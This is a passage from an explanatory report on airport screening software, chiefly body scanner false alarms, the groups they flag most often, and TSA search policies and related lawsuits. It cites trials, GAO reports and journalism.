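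The software's misses are hard to find because nobody opens a bag that it has wrongly passed, whereas officers learn of a false alarm when they open the flagged bag and find it harmless. A partial remedy is to show officers a random sample of the unflagged images. In a lane that screens 200 bags an hour and flags ten, a 10 per cent sample would add 19 images, so officers would review 29 an hour rather than all 200.

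Such a sample would catch very little. In the example with 1,000 knives, it would recover about six of the 60 lost when officers see only flagged bags. Its main use would be to estimate how often the software misses something, and even that would require many bags. If one bag in 1,000 contains a forgotten knife and the software misses one knife in ten, the sample would include a missed knife about once in every 100,000 bags screened. If officers noticed 60 per cent of these missed knives, they would find one in about every 830 hours of operation in a single lane. An airport with 50 busy lanes would find one roughly every 17 hours, so a large airport could have a useful estimate within months, while a small one might wait years.

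Officers might also stop looking carefully at the sampled images, since almost none would contain anything prohibited. An airport could mix them with the flagged images and hide the software's frames until the officer had made a first judgement. Officers would then search every image properly and keep up their practice with ordinary bags. Searching some unflagged bags by hand would give a more reliable count than reviewing images would. At three minutes a bag, searching 1 per cent of unflagged bags would take an officer about six minutes per lane each hour.

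A random sample gives the fairest estimate of how often the software fails. To stop more prohibited items, the airport should also show officers the images whose confidence scores fell just below the threshold. This would help with items the software almost recognised. But an unfamiliar weapon may produce a very low score or none at all, and officers would then have a chance to see it only through the random sample.

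## How does a body scanner decide whom to flag, and why can an officer not simply dismiss the alarm?

A body scanner flags a traveller when its software detects something on the body that differs from what it treats as normal for a clothed person. The officer cannot dismiss the alarm by inspecting an image, as a colleague at an X-ray screen might, because the scanner shows only a generic outline of a body with the location of the alarm marked.

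### From radio waves to a yellow box

The traveller stands still in the scanner, in many models with both arms raised, while antennas send out millimetre waves, which have wavelengths of 1 to 10 millimetres. The waves reflect from skin and from objects under the clothing. A computer uses the timing and strength of the reflections to work out where each reflecting surface is. If an object one centimetre thick lies against the skin, the waves it reflects travel two centimetres less, out and back, than waves reflected by the skin beside it, so they return about 67 trillionths of a second earlier. The computer combines many such measurements into a three-dimensional image of the body and whatever is on it.

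Software then searches the image for anomalies. In ProPublica's 2011 investigation *Sweating Bullets*, an executive of the manufacturer L-3 Communications said the software looks for "objects that are not supposed to be there". Unlike explosives detection, it does not estimate what an object is made of, so an alarm means only that something at a certain place on the body looks unusual. When an anomaly is strong enough to count as an alarm, a yellow box appears at roughly that place on the outline, such as over the right ankle or the left elbow.

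Harmless things can look unusual to a scanner. Water reflects millimetre waves, so a patch of sweat can resemble an object. Doug McMakin, who led the development of the scanner at a US government laboratory, told ProPublica that some fabrics let the waves through better than others, and that several layers can form a barrier. Engineers can train the software to recognise common patterns, such as the left breast pocket of a man's shirt, but bodies and clothes vary widely. Developers also lacked training examples because airport scanners did not save their images, to protect privacy.

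### Why nobody looks at the image

When TSA began installing body scanners for routine screening in 2009, officers interpreted the images. GAO's *Advanced Imaging Technology* (2014) reports that an officer in a separate room, who could not see the traveller, examined each image and told colleagues at the checkpoint whether to search further. TSA sped up the installation after a man tried to blow up an airliner on 25 December 2009. Many people objected to strangers seeing detailed images of their bodies. In July 2011, TSA began replacing the officers who viewed the images with software. Congress required the software in 2012, and by June 2013 every TSA body scanner had it. By then TSA had removed all its X-ray body scanners because their manufacturer could not produce the software in time.

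The change gave travellers privacy and a shorter search, since an officer who knows where the anomaly is can pat down one area instead of the whole body. But it also removed the person who could look at an odd shape and see that it was a button. Kip Hawley, who ran TSA from 2005 to 2009, told ProPublica that trained officers had learned to recognise normal patterns of sweat, and that false alarms had never become a serious problem.

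Most of the evidence suggests that software raised more false alarms than human viewers did. GAO found this in laboratory tests from 2009 to 2012, although the public version of its report leaves out the rates. In 2010, France tested the scanners with software and with human viewers on more than 8,000 passengers flying from Paris to New York. A spokesman for its civil aviation authority told ProPublica that false alarms were more frequent with the software, but would not give figures.

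In an older test, the laboratory that developed the scanner tried it at Seattle-Tacoma airport in 1996. People new to the machine had up to 27 seconds to judge each image, and their false alarm rate was 31 per cent. Four years later the researchers ran the same images through an early version of the software, which had a false alarm rate of 38.5 per cent at a high sensitivity setting and 17 per cent at a low one. They called the results comparable. Because the viewers were beginners, the test is weak evidence of how the software compares with the experienced officers it later replaced.

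### What the officer can still decide

For bags, the joint hit rate can include threats that the machine missed and the officer spotted in the image. With a body scanner that part disappears. If *H* is the share of people carrying a prohibited item whom the scanner flags, and *D* is the share of those flagged whose item the officer then finds, then

joint hit rate = *H* × *D*

Body scanning combines automatic referral with an extreme form of alarm-only viewing, in which officers see no images. They could still notice something suspicious with their own eyes, but the scanner gives them no help with a traveller it has passed. If a scanner flagged 90 per cent of travellers carrying prohibited items, and officers found 90 per cent of the items on those travellers, together they would stop 81 per cent.

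According to GAO, US officers have to resolve each alarm by patting down the marked area, though GAO also lists visual inspection among their duties. An officer can presumably resolve an alarm by eye if the marked area covers something in plain view, but cannot do so for anything under clothing. In 2014, TSA's procedures required at least one male and one female officer at every lane with a scanner, in addition to the officer who directed travellers into it.

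The officer cannot decline to search, but can search more or less thoroughly. When a pat-down finds nothing, GAO points out, either there was nothing to find or the officer missed it. Nobody at the checkpoint can tell which. The cry-wolf effect could therefore still make searches less thorough. An officer who has found nothing after the last 50 alarms may pat down the next traveller quickly, and nobody would record that as a dismissed alarm. Whether officers do this is not publicly known, because GAO had to remove its findings on how well they resolve these alarms from the published report.

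### What set off the alarms in Hamburg

The most detailed public figures on false alarms come from a German trial and are now dated. Two L-3 scanners with automatic detection software screened 809,000 passengers at Hamburg airport from September 2010 to July 2011. The interior ministry gave ProPublica a breakdown of the false alarms. The other figures come from the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erfolgloser Feldtest mit Körperscannern in Hamburg* (2011), which contains the government's written answers to questions from members of parliament.

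| Result of the scan | Per 100 passengers |
|---|---|
| No alarm | 31 |
| Alarm, and the passenger was carrying something | 15 |
| Alarm caused by sweat, buttons or folds in clothing | 39 |
| Alarm caused by movement during the scan | 10 |
| Alarm with no cause found | 5 |

The last three rows add up to 54 per cent of all passengers, which is the false alarm rate that journalists usually quote. Engineers normally calculate the rate as a share of only the passengers who had nothing on them, which gives about 64 per cent (54 out of 85). This assumes that everyone who passed without an alarm was carrying nothing, which nobody checked.

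The 15 passengers in the second row were hardly ever dangerous either. *Technology trashed* (Mara, 2011) reported that they had prohibited items in their pockets, but the government said only that officers found various objects, some of them prohibited. Others were coins and tissues. A body scanner's alarm counts as true if any object is in the marked place, so a forgotten coin makes the machine look accurate. If only prohibited items counted, the false alarm rate would have been close to 69 per cent. An earlier DW news report, *Sub-par scanning*, said that seven in ten scans had produced an unnecessary alarm and listed boots, zips, pleats and layers of clothing among the causes.

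The manufacturer blamed the way the trial was run. Its executive said the alarm rate depends on how diligently officers ask passengers to take off belts, boots and bulky sweaters and to stand correctly. The interior ministry replied that it had specially trained its staff and given passengers a leaflet with those instructions. In its answers to parliament, the government attributed the alarms to the software and to its own strict detection requirements. New software introduced during the trial reduced the alarm rate by only about five percentage points, and the minister decided to wait for better machines.

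### Rates from other trials

Other trials from the same period had very different results, all of them reported by ProPublica.

| Place and year | Type of scanner | Who interpreted the scan | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, 2010–11 | Millimetre wave | Software | 54% |
| Rome and Milan, 2011 | Millimetre wave | Software | 23% |
| Manchester, up to 2011 | X-ray | Officers | under 5% |

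L-3 said the results varied because each country chose its own settings for what to detect and ignore. That could explain why the Italian rate was less than half the German one, but without the detection rates nobody can tell whether the Italian scanners were better adjusted or just less sensitive. Manchester's figure even included passengers who had left keys in their pockets. Sweat was not a problem at Manchester because its scanners used X-rays, which pass through water more easily than millimetre waves do. Officers there were also still looking at images. The European Union prohibited X-ray body scanners in November 2011.

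ProPublica also commissioned an online poll in the United States. Of 367 people who remembered going through a body scanner in the previous six months, about 11 per cent said an officer had patted them down even though they had nothing on them. The poll also covered X-ray scanners, and TSA was only starting to install the software at the time.

TSA could have produced a much better figure for the false alarm rate. GAO noted in 2014 that the agency's scanners had to record how many passengers they scanned, how many set off an alarm and where on the body the alarm was. TSA let managers at each airport decide what to do with these records and did not analyse them centrally. It had set a maximum false alarm rate, but this was not one of the key requirements that could lead it to reject a scanner. Laboratory tests gave only a rough idea of the rate at airports, because GAO's statistical analysis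 found a wide margin of error and the rate varied with the traveller's build and headwear. TSA told GAO that the rate could increase its annual staffing costs, but it had not studied by how much.

### The button for male or female

Until 2023, officers at US checkpoints looked at each traveller before the scan and pressed a pink or a blue button to indicate whether the person was a woman or a man. *Aviation Security* (Sherman, 2023), a GAO director's testimony to a House subcommittee, describes the practice based on interviews with officers at four airports.

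The button in effect selected which body the software would treat as normal. Lead officers at one of the airports said the software would register anything that differed from its standard as a potential threat. If an officer pressed the wrong button, part of the traveller's own body could differ from that standard, and a box would appear over the chest or groin, leading to a pat-down there. This could happen to anyone whose appearance misled the officer, but it happened most predictably to transgender travellers.

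TSA changed its search procedures before it changed the scanner software. TSA (2022) announced that officers could use "less invasive screening procedures" for certain passengers who set off an alarm in a sensitive area. According to TSA's advice page for travellers, *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming*, this rule took effect in May 2022 and would last until new software arrived. TSA did not publicly describe these procedures, but it said they would reduce pat-downs without compromising security. If that is right, some of the earlier pat-downs were unnecessary even though the scanner had raised an alarm.

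### Did the new software halve the false alarms?

Congress gave TSA $18.6 million in its 2022 budget to develop, test and install a single algorithm for all travellers. Baker (2023), in *Leidos to upgrade TSA’s security screening software*, reported that the contractor Leidos would update more than 1,000 scanners. By June 2023 the new software was in place at about 340 airports, and officers now press one "scan" button for everybody.

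TSA says the software cuts the false alarm rate by 50 per cent. It first gave this figure on its page for travellers before the national installation was complete, so the figure began as a forecast. Later in 2023, TSA official Austin Gould repeated it to a House subcommittee as a description of the software in use, according to Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective*. TSA does not appear to have published the test data behind the claim, or the false alarm rate from either before or after the change.

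Pat-down rates are the closest thing to a public baseline. TSA officials told GAO that about 52 per cent of passengers received a pat-down in the agency's 2022 assessment. In May and June 2023, the figure was 25 to 27 per cent at about 20 airports with the new software. This drop of about half is consistent with the claim.

But some passengers have a pat-down without a false alarm, because they left something in a pocket or refused the scan. If 10 in every 100 passengers had a pat-down for reasons like these in both years, false alarms would have fallen from 42 to about 16 per 100, or by more than 60 per cent, and TSA's claim would understate the drop. A difference between the airports sampled in the two years could also make the estimate too high or too low. GAO's *Aviation Security*, which tracks what TSA has done about GAO's recommendations, describes the 2023 figures as a check that the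 update was working as intended. In October 2023 TSA was still only planning to work out how many alarms were false and what caused them.

TSA also says that the new software detects more threats. If so, it must be better at telling objects from bodies and clothes, because moving a threshold could not have both reduced false alarms and increased detection. Suppose the old software flagged 90 per cent of people carrying a prohibited item and half of those carrying nothing. On the bell-curve model used earlier for bags, raising the threshold until it flagged only a quarter of people carrying nothing would have reduced its detection rate to about 73 per cent. The required detection rates are classified, so the public cannot check whether detection improved.

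Even after the change, about one passenger in four at the sampled airports had a pat-down. L-3 told ProPublica in 2011 that clothing and sweat had not caused a high rate of false alarms in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with the old figure of 52 per cent. The scanners that Leidos updated are from the same product line as the two in Hamburg.

### Faster scans and walking through

In April 2024 Amsterdam's Schiphol airport finished replacing all 53 of its body scanners with newer, faster models that analyse a traveller in under three seconds. According to DutchNews.nl's *Schiphol introduces three-second scanners ahead of holiday rush*, the airport said the new scanners lead to fewer physical searches, but it did not say how many fewer.

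The German manufacturer Rohde & Schwarz makes a scanner in which the traveller stands between two flat panels with arms down. Rohde & Schwarz (2026) reported more than 2,000 in use worldwide, including over 100 in the United States, where TSA was buying more for cities hosting the 2026 football World Cup. The scan takes milliseconds, too little time for most people to move much, so it should reduce false alarms caused by movement, one of the causes in Hamburg, but not those caused by sweat or thick clothing.

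Atlanta's airport had 17 of these scanners in January 2026 and expected 12 more by the end of March. TSA's director for Georgia said in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta hit TSA record in 2025 with 30 million passengers* (2026) that the new machines "make adjustments to algorithms" over time, which can reduce false alarms. Neither the manufacturer nor TSA gave a rate. In 2017, members of the German parliament asked for the rate of an earlier model from the same company. The government replied in Deutscher Bundestag's *Betrieb von Körperscannern auf deutschen Flughäfen* (2017) that the alarm rate depended mainly on whether passengers had emptied their pockets and stood still, and that the model had clearly reduced the number of full manual checks. No false alarm rate measured at an airport in 2025 or 2026 appears to be public, so the newest scanners may be far better than those in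 Hamburg, but outsiders cannot say by how much.

Miles (2025), in *Frankfurt becomes world’s first airport to regularly use walk-through security scanners*, reported that after a year-long trial at Frankfurt, Germany's federal police had approved a scanner that people walk through at normal speed. About 18,000 passengers a day use the checkpoint where it stands. Movement caused nearly a fifth of the false alarms in Hamburg, and the software in a walk-through scanner always has to interpret a moving body. The trial was meant to compare the machine directly with the airport's existing two-panel scanners. That comparison could show whether walking raises the false alarm rate, but the airport and the manufacturer announced the approval without giving either scanner's rate. As with other body scanners, staff check only the marked area, according to Passenger Terminal Today.

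McMakin suggested a way to recover some of the judgement that was lost with the images. An ordinary camera could photograph the traveller during the scan, and software could compare the photograph with the anomaly to check whether a button or a zip explained it. The photograph would show a clothed person, so it would raise fewer objections than the old images did.

### Letting travellers resolve their own alarms

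In 2024, TSA began a trial in Las Vegas that let travellers respond to alarms themselves first. It was open to members of PreCheck, TSA's programme for travellers it has vetted in advance. A display showed travellers where they had set off an alarm, so they could remove the object and go through the self-service scanner again, with officers standing by to help. If the second scan raised no alarm, the machine had cleared the alarm instead of an officer, and nobody had to touch the traveller.

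How many pat-downs this could avoid depends on what causes the alarms. In Hamburg, about one in five alarms (15 of every 69) came from an object that the passenger could have taken out. A second scan might also have cleared the ten caused by movement, bringing the total to just over a third. Most of the rest came from folds, which a traveller can smooth out, and from sweat and sewn-on buttons, which are harder to do anything about. Self-service should therefore work better with newer scanners if sweat, buttons and folds set them off less often and forgotten objects cause a larger share of the remaining alarms.

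## Which travellers are flagged by mistake most often, and what does a search cost them?

People in turbans or wigs, Black women with natural or braided hair, transgender travellers and people who wear medical devices appear to set off false alarms on body scanners more often than others. Laboratory tests have measured a difference only for headwear and body weight, and the false-alarm rates are secret. For the other groups, the evidence consists of officers' observations, complaints, surveys and travellers' accounts.

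### Headwear and hair

In a 2014 analysis of the laboratory tests, GAO found that scanners with automatic software raised more false alarms on people wearing turbans or wigs, and more on overweight and obese people than on people of normal weight. Outsiders don't have the rates, so they cannot tell how much a turban raises the chance of a false alarm. The tests date from 2009 to 2012, and TSA has updated the software since.

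Sherman, the GAO director who later testified about the male and female buttons, examined the question again in a November 2022 report. Investigators visited four airports and held 12 discussion groups with officers. In every group, officers said they had seen scanners alarm frequently on transgender travellers, people in religious headwear or people with coarse hair. These officers watch scans all day and have little reason to exaggerate the scanners' faults. But they may remember an awkward pat-down better than an ordinary one, and four airports cannot represent the whole country.

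At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on profiling in June 2019, a representative of the Sikh Coalition said that turbans trigger so many alarms that Sikhs are virtually guaranteed a further check. The laboratory results also show that turbans cause more alarms, though not necessarily as many as the representative described. No test result for headscarves appears to be public.

The largest collection of accounts of hair searches comes from ProPublica, which asked people about them in 2019 and received 720 replies. Of these, 311 came from people who identified as Black only and 313 from people who identified as white only. Black Americans make up about a seventh of the population, so they were heavily overrepresented among the replies. But people chose whether to reply, and someone who felt humiliated by a search is more likely to write in than someone who wasn't bothered. Most of the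 Black women who replied called the searches intrusive and disrespectful, while most of the white women did not mind them or found them a minor annoyance.

One white woman, who flies about four times a month, said officers searched her hair when she left it curly but not when she had straightened it. If she is right, the scanner reacts to the volume and texture of hair, regardless of the traveller's race. Most of the burden would still fall on Black women. Dorian Wanzer, who travels often for work, told ProPublica that officers search her hair after almost every scan, whether she wears an Afro, braids or twists.

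Complaints to TSA about racial discrimination in hair searches rose from 73 in 2017 to 105 in 2018, though publicity may explain the increase. A senior TSA official denied that the searches were discriminatory, and said that she was white and had her hair searched every time she travelled. Yet in 2018 the agency had asked manufacturers for ideas to improve screening of hair and headwear "in compliance with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act", which prohibits racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. TSA would not say whether it had ever found a weapon in a passenger's hair.

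### Transgender travellers

Complaints and surveys differ widely on how often transgender travellers have trouble. ProPublica counted 298 complaints about transgender screening between January 2016 and April 2019. These were 5 per cent of all civil rights complaints to TSA, though transgender people make up slightly less than 1 per cent of the population. The count probably missed some complaints, because TSA had filed at least one transgender woman's complaint under "not transgender".

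In the 2015 US Transgender Survey, 53 per cent of the 27,715 respondents had been through airport security in the previous year. Of those travellers, 43 per cent, or about 6,300 people, reported at least one problem related to their gender identity or expression. Sherman notes that TSA received only 131 complaints about transgender screening in the following year. Even if every complaint had come from a survey respondent, that would be one for every 48 people who reported a problem.

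The survey doesn't measure false alarms either, because its participants volunteered and a problem could be an officer's remark or a question about a document. According to AviationPros' *TSA Required Strip-Search of Transgender Teen in NC, Violating Rights, Lawsuit Says* (2021), 4 per cent of the problems involved a request to lift or take off clothing.

ProPublica also collected 174 accounts from transgender and gender nonconforming travellers, only 14 of whom had complained to TSA. Many of the others did not know how to complain, feared revealing that they were transgender, or did not want to relive the experience. An agency that judges its scanners by complaints will therefore badly underestimate the trouble they cause, especially for people who would have to disclose something private to complain.

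### Prostheses and medical devices

Alarm rates for people with prostheses, ostomy bags (pouches worn on the abdomen to collect waste after surgery) or other medical devices do not appear to be public. These devices would understandably cause alarms because they are not part of the body. Unlike hair or a transgender woman's anatomy, which the software mistakes for an object, a medical device is an object, but the traveller needs it and cannot simply put it in a tray.

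The method used in the Hamburg trial counts an alarm on an ostomy bag as true, so a scanner could have a very low false alarm rate and still send the same patient for a pat-down on every trip.

Some people with disabilities get a pat-down even when no alarm has gone off. Disability organisations told Sherman that wheelchair users who cannot use the body scanner have to accept a manual search, and sometimes wait a long time for an officer of the same gender. TSA officials said the metal detector is the main screening method for people who cannot hold the scanner's pose.

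Many complaints are about disability. In 2019 TSA received 939 complaints about medication and medical supplies, 745 about wheelchairs and scooters, 678 about other mobility disabilities and 510 about diabetes. The largest single category was racial profiling, with 1,175. But these complaints cover every part of the checkpoint, including the inspection of medicines in bags, so they can't be used to count scanner alarms.

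### What TSA has counted since 2022

The government accepted all four recommendations in Sherman's report, and GAO's follow-up lists three as implemented. TSA collected more data on who goes on to further screening and put clearer complaint notices at checkpoints, with a code that opens the online form. In January 2025 it moved complaints into a single system that records the technology involved and the outcome. The most important recommendation was still open in early 2026, because TSA had not assessed whether its screening practices comply with its own policies against discrimination.

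The new data do not show which groups the scanners flag. They consist mainly of overall pat-down rates before and after the 2023 software update, and a form that records whether a passenger has a disability. TSA reported that additional screening took less time for people with disabilities in its sample than for other passengers, but the sample was small, and these times do not show how often either group is searched.

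A lower average can hide a wider gap between groups. Suppose one passenger in 100 belongs to a group that has a pat-down 80 per cent of the time, and the overall rate is 52 per cent. The rate for everyone else is then just under 52 per cent, so people in the group are patted down about one and a half times as often. If new software halves the overall rate but leaves the group's rate at 80 per cent, the rate for everyone else falls to about 25 per cent, and people in the group are patted down more than three times as often. TSA's published figures are consistent with both this outcome and one in which every group benefited equally.

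### The Erway case

In May 2019, Jamii Erway, a 15-year-old transgender girl, was flying from Raleigh-Durham airport in North Carolina with her mother, Kimberly, when the scanner raised an alarm over her groin. According to the family's complaint, as summarised by Alonso and Riess in *Mother sues TSA over request to strip search her transgender teen*, Jamii told the officer at the scanner that she was transgender and asked for another scan with the other gender button. The complaint says the officer refused and called a supervisor.

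The supervisor said that Jamii could not leave the checkpoint until she had been strip-searched in a private room, then told Kimberly to make her daughter comply. When Kimberly refused, the supervisor called a police officer, who said he would not help detain the girl. Kimberly and Jamii left, rented a car and drove about 600 miles instead of flying.

According to the complaint, TSA's procedure for such an alarm was a brief pat-down. The family's lawyer, Jonathan Corbett, said agency policy did not allow officers to demand that anyone undress in this way. A TSA spokesperson declined to discuss the case but told The Daily Tar Heel that the agency does not strip-search any traveller (*Transgender teen asked to submit to TSA strip search at RDU*, 2021).

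If the family's account is right, the machine caused only the alarm, which was a predictable error. Another scan might have cleared it within seconds, and an ordinary pat-down would have settled it within minutes, though with an unwelcome touch. People then decided to threaten a strip search and call the police. Either better software or an officer willing to press a different button would have prevented the whole sequence.

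Today reported that the family first sued in April 2020 and that the court dismissed the case that November. According to Corbett, they had not given TSA proper notice of the claim. They sued again in August 2021, alleging, among other things, an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. They asked for damages and an order to prevent a repeat. According to the suit, Jamii, who used to fly several times a year, had not been able to fly since the incident and suffered anxiety, shaking and nausea when reminded of it.

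The court dismissed the claim against the government in August 2022 for lack of jurisdiction. Carolina Journal reported that in 2023 the federal appeals court for the region decided, in another traveller's case, that people may sue over such conduct by TSA officers. Corbett represented that traveller too. Jamii Erway asked the court to reopen her case, explaining that when the claim was dismissed she had only recently turned 18 and her mother was gravely ill.

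In March 2024 the judge refused to reopen the case, *Erway v. United States Transportation Security Administration et al*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina. He or she expressed sympathy but held that Erway should have appealed in 2022 and that a later change in the law does not reopen a finished case. The other traveller could continue her suit because she had appealed. No court decided whether the officers had behaved as Erway said.

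### How a search can humiliate

Most pat-downs are far less dramatic than this, but the argument about dignity applies even when officers follow the rules. The person searched has done nothing wrong and has little choice but to consent, because anyone who refuses cannot fly. The officer touches parts of the body that strangers do not normally touch. Peter Neffenger, who ran TSA from 2015 to 2017, told ProPublica that pat-downs are "by definition, invasive".

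A search can also force a traveller to disclose something private. The officer wants to know what is under the yellow box, and the explanation may be a colostomy, a mastectomy or a gender transition. The traveller must either tell a stranger, perhaps within earshot of a queue, or say nothing and let the officer find it by hand. The transgender rights organisation A4TE points out in *Travel & Airport Security* that the procedures can reveal that someone is transgender against their will, and calls them especially traumatic for children.

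Some travellers say officers made them undress as well as touching them. TSA says it does not conduct strip searches, but women who are not transgender have made allegations similar to Erway's. Legal Newsline reported on Elizabeth Koletas, who was pregnant in 2022 and chose a pat-down over the scanner to protect her unborn child. Officers noticed something under her clothes and ordered her to pull down her underwear, although she had told them, correctly, that it was tissue to absorb bleeding. In a case before the Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, a traveller alleged that officers made her lower her trousers over what proved to be an ordinary hygiene product, and that she has regularly had symptoms of panic when flying since.

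Repetition makes all of this worse. A traveller with a 25 per cent chance of a pat-down on each trip can expect five in 20 trips, at random, and can blame bad luck. If a turban or prosthesis sets off the scanner 95 per cent of the time, its wearer can expect 19, and knows before leaving home that a search is almost certain. Terra Fox, a transgender woman who cannot avoid flying for work, told ProPublica that she cries and feels humiliated every time she travels.

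The Sikh Coalition argued that other passengers who repeatedly see Sikhs, Muslims, Arabs and Hindus set off a supposedly neutral machine conclude that these groups are dangerous. A search that finds nothing does not correct this impression, because most of the onlookers have left for their gates by then.

Even a lawful, polite and quick search is a real burden on the traveller, and a few groups bear it again and again. An airport should therefore use the least intrusive check that would resolve the alarm. This does not imply that officers should stop searching people.

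### "The machine treats everyone alike"

Officers told Sherman's team that the alarms have nothing to do with discrimination. They said the software applies one standard to everybody and an officer has to resolve every alarm. Baggy clothes and sequins also cause alarms.

This is a fair defence of the officers, who did not choose the standard and must follow it, but a weaker defence of the system. Somebody chose the standard, and one that fits some bodies better than others will produce unequal results however uniformly officers apply it. Nelson, of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, a civil rights organisation, told Congress in 2019 that a policy can use no discretion "on the front end" and still harm Black women disproportionately through the scanner's false positives.

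Most pat-downs are probably brief, as defenders also say, although Fox said that hers took so long that she missed her flight. But the length of a search is a poor guide to how much it harms the traveller. Allister McGuire, a transgender man, told ProPublica that he did not fly for five years after officers in St. Louis made him remove the garment that flattened his chest and then touched him.

The risk that missed explosives will kill people is a very good reason to resolve every alarm somehow. The man who tried to destroy an airliner in December 2009 had the explosives on his body, and an airport that stopped checking sensitive areas, or people of a certain appearance, would be failing everyone on board. But that risk does not justify any particular method, least of all making someone undress when a second scan or a swab would resolve the alarm.

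### If officers could waive an alarm

An officer who sees a turban under a yellow box has a good idea of what caused the alarm. But if the officer could wave the traveller through on that basis, as a colleague at an X-ray screen may clear a jar of food, somebody would have to decide whose explanation to believe.

Suppose a scanner flags 25 of every 100 harmless travellers in one group and 90 of every 100 in another. The table compares three ways of handling the alarms.

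| What officers do | Searches per 100, group flagged less | Searches per 100, group flagged more | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search after every alarm | 25 | 90 | 3.6 |
| Waive half the alarms in each group | 12.5 | 45 | 3.6 |
| Waive 80% of alarms in the group flagged less, 40% in the other | 5 | 54 | 10.8 |

In the last row, officers are biased and the gap between the groups triples. Yet even the group they trust less has 36 fewer searches per 100 travellers than under the strict rule. Someone could accept biased discretion if they mainly want fewer searches, but not if they mainly want equal treatment. Travellers who are still searched would also have a new grievance that a machine's mistake alone would not cause, because an officer looked at them and chose not to believe them.

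There is some reason to expect bias, but no measurement of it. TSA has said that officers may search hair without an alarm if they cannot clear it by eye. Jazzmen Knoderer, who is Black, told ProPublica that officers searched her hair on three consecutive trips between 2012 and 2014, before she had been through any machine. Abre' Conner, a lawyer with the American Civil Liberties Union, argued that such discretion enables profiling, but she also said that Black officers seemed just as likely as white ones to search hair. TSA once collected demographic data on the people its officers picked out for suspicious behaviour. The data could have shown whether officers picked out some groups more than others, but TSA never analysed it for that purpose.

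A waiver would also leave the area that set off the alarm unscreened. If a scanner flags 90 per cent of people carrying a prohibited item and 25 per cent of everyone else, an alarm makes such an item about 3.6 times as likely as it was before the scan. For a traveller whose turban sets off the scanner 95 per cent of the time even with nothing hidden in it, an alarm makes an item at most 1.05 times as likely. The alarm therefore gives the officer almost no reason to suspect this traveller, but the scan has not cleared them either, because the scanner would almost always alarm whether or not an item was there.

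These travellers therefore need a different check that works on them. Officers could choose how to resolve an alarm from a short list of methods, but they would have to resolve every one. The most a biased officer could do would be to choose a rougher method over a gentler one, and supervisors could look for a pattern in those choices if TSA recorded them.

### Gentler ways to resolve an alarm

TSA already lets travellers in loose headwear, including religious headwear, pat it down themselves instead of having an officer touch it. An officer then swabs their hands for traces of explosives and passes a hand-held metal detector over the headwear. The same rule applies to everyone who wears a turban. TSA could consider a similar check for hair or medical devices if tests showed that it found threats about as well as an officer's pat-down. No such comparison appears to be public.

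A second scan is even less intrusive. In June 2022 TSA clarified that officers could scan a traveller again after an alarm in a sensitive area if the traveller disclosed a gender that did not match the button the officer had pressed. Before that, officers at the four airports had given Sherman's team conflicting accounts of whether they could. Erway had asked for this option three years earlier, but travellers still had to disclose their gender to get it. One officer told ProPublica that she avoided the problem by pointing at the screen and asking, "Did I scan you right?"

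The 2023 software removed the buttons, which eliminated that error. Better algorithms should also reduce false alarms caused by hair, and TSA planned further updates for 2026 that had reduced alarms in testing. But an update can move false alarms from one part of the body to another. In early trials at two airports, the gender-neutral software led to more groin pat-downs. TSA said it had fixed this, and later tests found no statistically significant increase. Even software that recognises every kind of body will still flag a prosthesis unless engineers train it to ignore such objects, which would be a risk.

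Travellers searched in a private room are hidden from onlookers but alone with the officers, and TSA told ProPublica that it has no cameras in these rooms. Several of the worst allegations concern what happened there, including one from Olivia, a lawyer and transgender woman who asked ProPublica to use only her middle name. In 2017, after two pat-downs in Fort Lauderdale, officers told her that she could not fly unless a man searched her. In tears, she lowered her clothes to show them she had no weapon. TSA replied to her complaint in writing that the officers had followed procedure, and did not mention that she had undressed.

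Olivia did not know she could bring a witness, and her fiancée was sitting on a bench nearby. Officers could offer every traveller this choice before closing the door, at almost no cost. Keeping video for longer would help with complaints about what happens outside the room. Travellers have 180 days to complain, but airport officials told Sherman's team that footage may be gone after 14 days.

Advance notice suits people whose condition is stable and who do not mind discussing it. TSA Cares, a telephone and online service, lets travellers ask for help 72 hours before a flight. A specially trained officer may then accompany them, but this does not exempt them from a search. The service received about 25,100 requests in 2021, roughly one for every 22,000 passengers screened. Transgender travellers seldom use it, and the officers who provide the help thought this was because these travellers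 do not want to draw attention to themselves.

### Who does the pat-down

Until 2025, TSA required searches to be done by an officer of the gender the traveller presented as. Under a 2021 policy, transgender officers searched travellers of the gender the officers identified with. On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order recognising only two sexes, which it described as unchangeable. Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2025), an aviation news site, quoted TSA confirming that it had rescinded the 2021 policy to comply with the order.

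According to *Mittereder v. Mullin et al Amended Complaint ECF 22* (2026), the directive dates from about 7 February 2025 and bars all transgender officers from patting down passengers or acting as witnesses in private rooms. Briefly's *Lawsuit challenges US ban on transgender TSA officers conducting pat-downs* quotes an internal document that bases pat-downs on the "biological sex" of both the traveller and the officer. A TSA spokesperson told Fox News that only male officers may search male passengers and only female officers may search female passengers.

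Under a literal reading of the new rule, a male officer would search a transgender woman. Olivia refused such a search in 2017, when TSA's policy forbade it. TSA does not appear to have explained publicly how an officer should determine a traveller's biological sex. Going by appearance would often lead to the same result as the old policy, while checking documents or asking questions would force the kind of disclosure that many transgender travellers fear most.

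Danielle Mittereder, a transgender woman and officer at Dulles airport near Washington, sued over the ban in November 2025 (WSB-TV, *Lawsuit challenges TSA's ban on transgender officers conducting pat-downs*). On 7 December 2026, federal judge Michael Nachmanoff ruled that TSA had illegally discriminated against her. The ruling applies only to Mittereder, and the judge postponed deciding the remedy, according to CLG News' *Biden-appointed judge orders DHS to let transgender TSA officer pat down women* (2026). The ruling concerns an officer's right to do her job and does not decide which officer should search a transgender traveller.

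Moore (2026), in *Federal Judge Rules Against TSA's Transgender Pat-Down Policy*, raised passenger privacy as an objection to the ruling. A woman who does not want a transgender officer to search her and a transgender woman who does not want a man to search her both want a say in who touches them. Assigning officers by biological sex satisfies only the first woman, while assigning them by gender identity satisfies only the second. Asking each traveller would come closer to satisfying both, but the checkpoint would need enough officers on shift to meet travellers' preferences, and wheelchair users already wait for an officer of the right gender under the simpler rule.

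## Do people correct wrong alerts about a traveller's identity or travel record?

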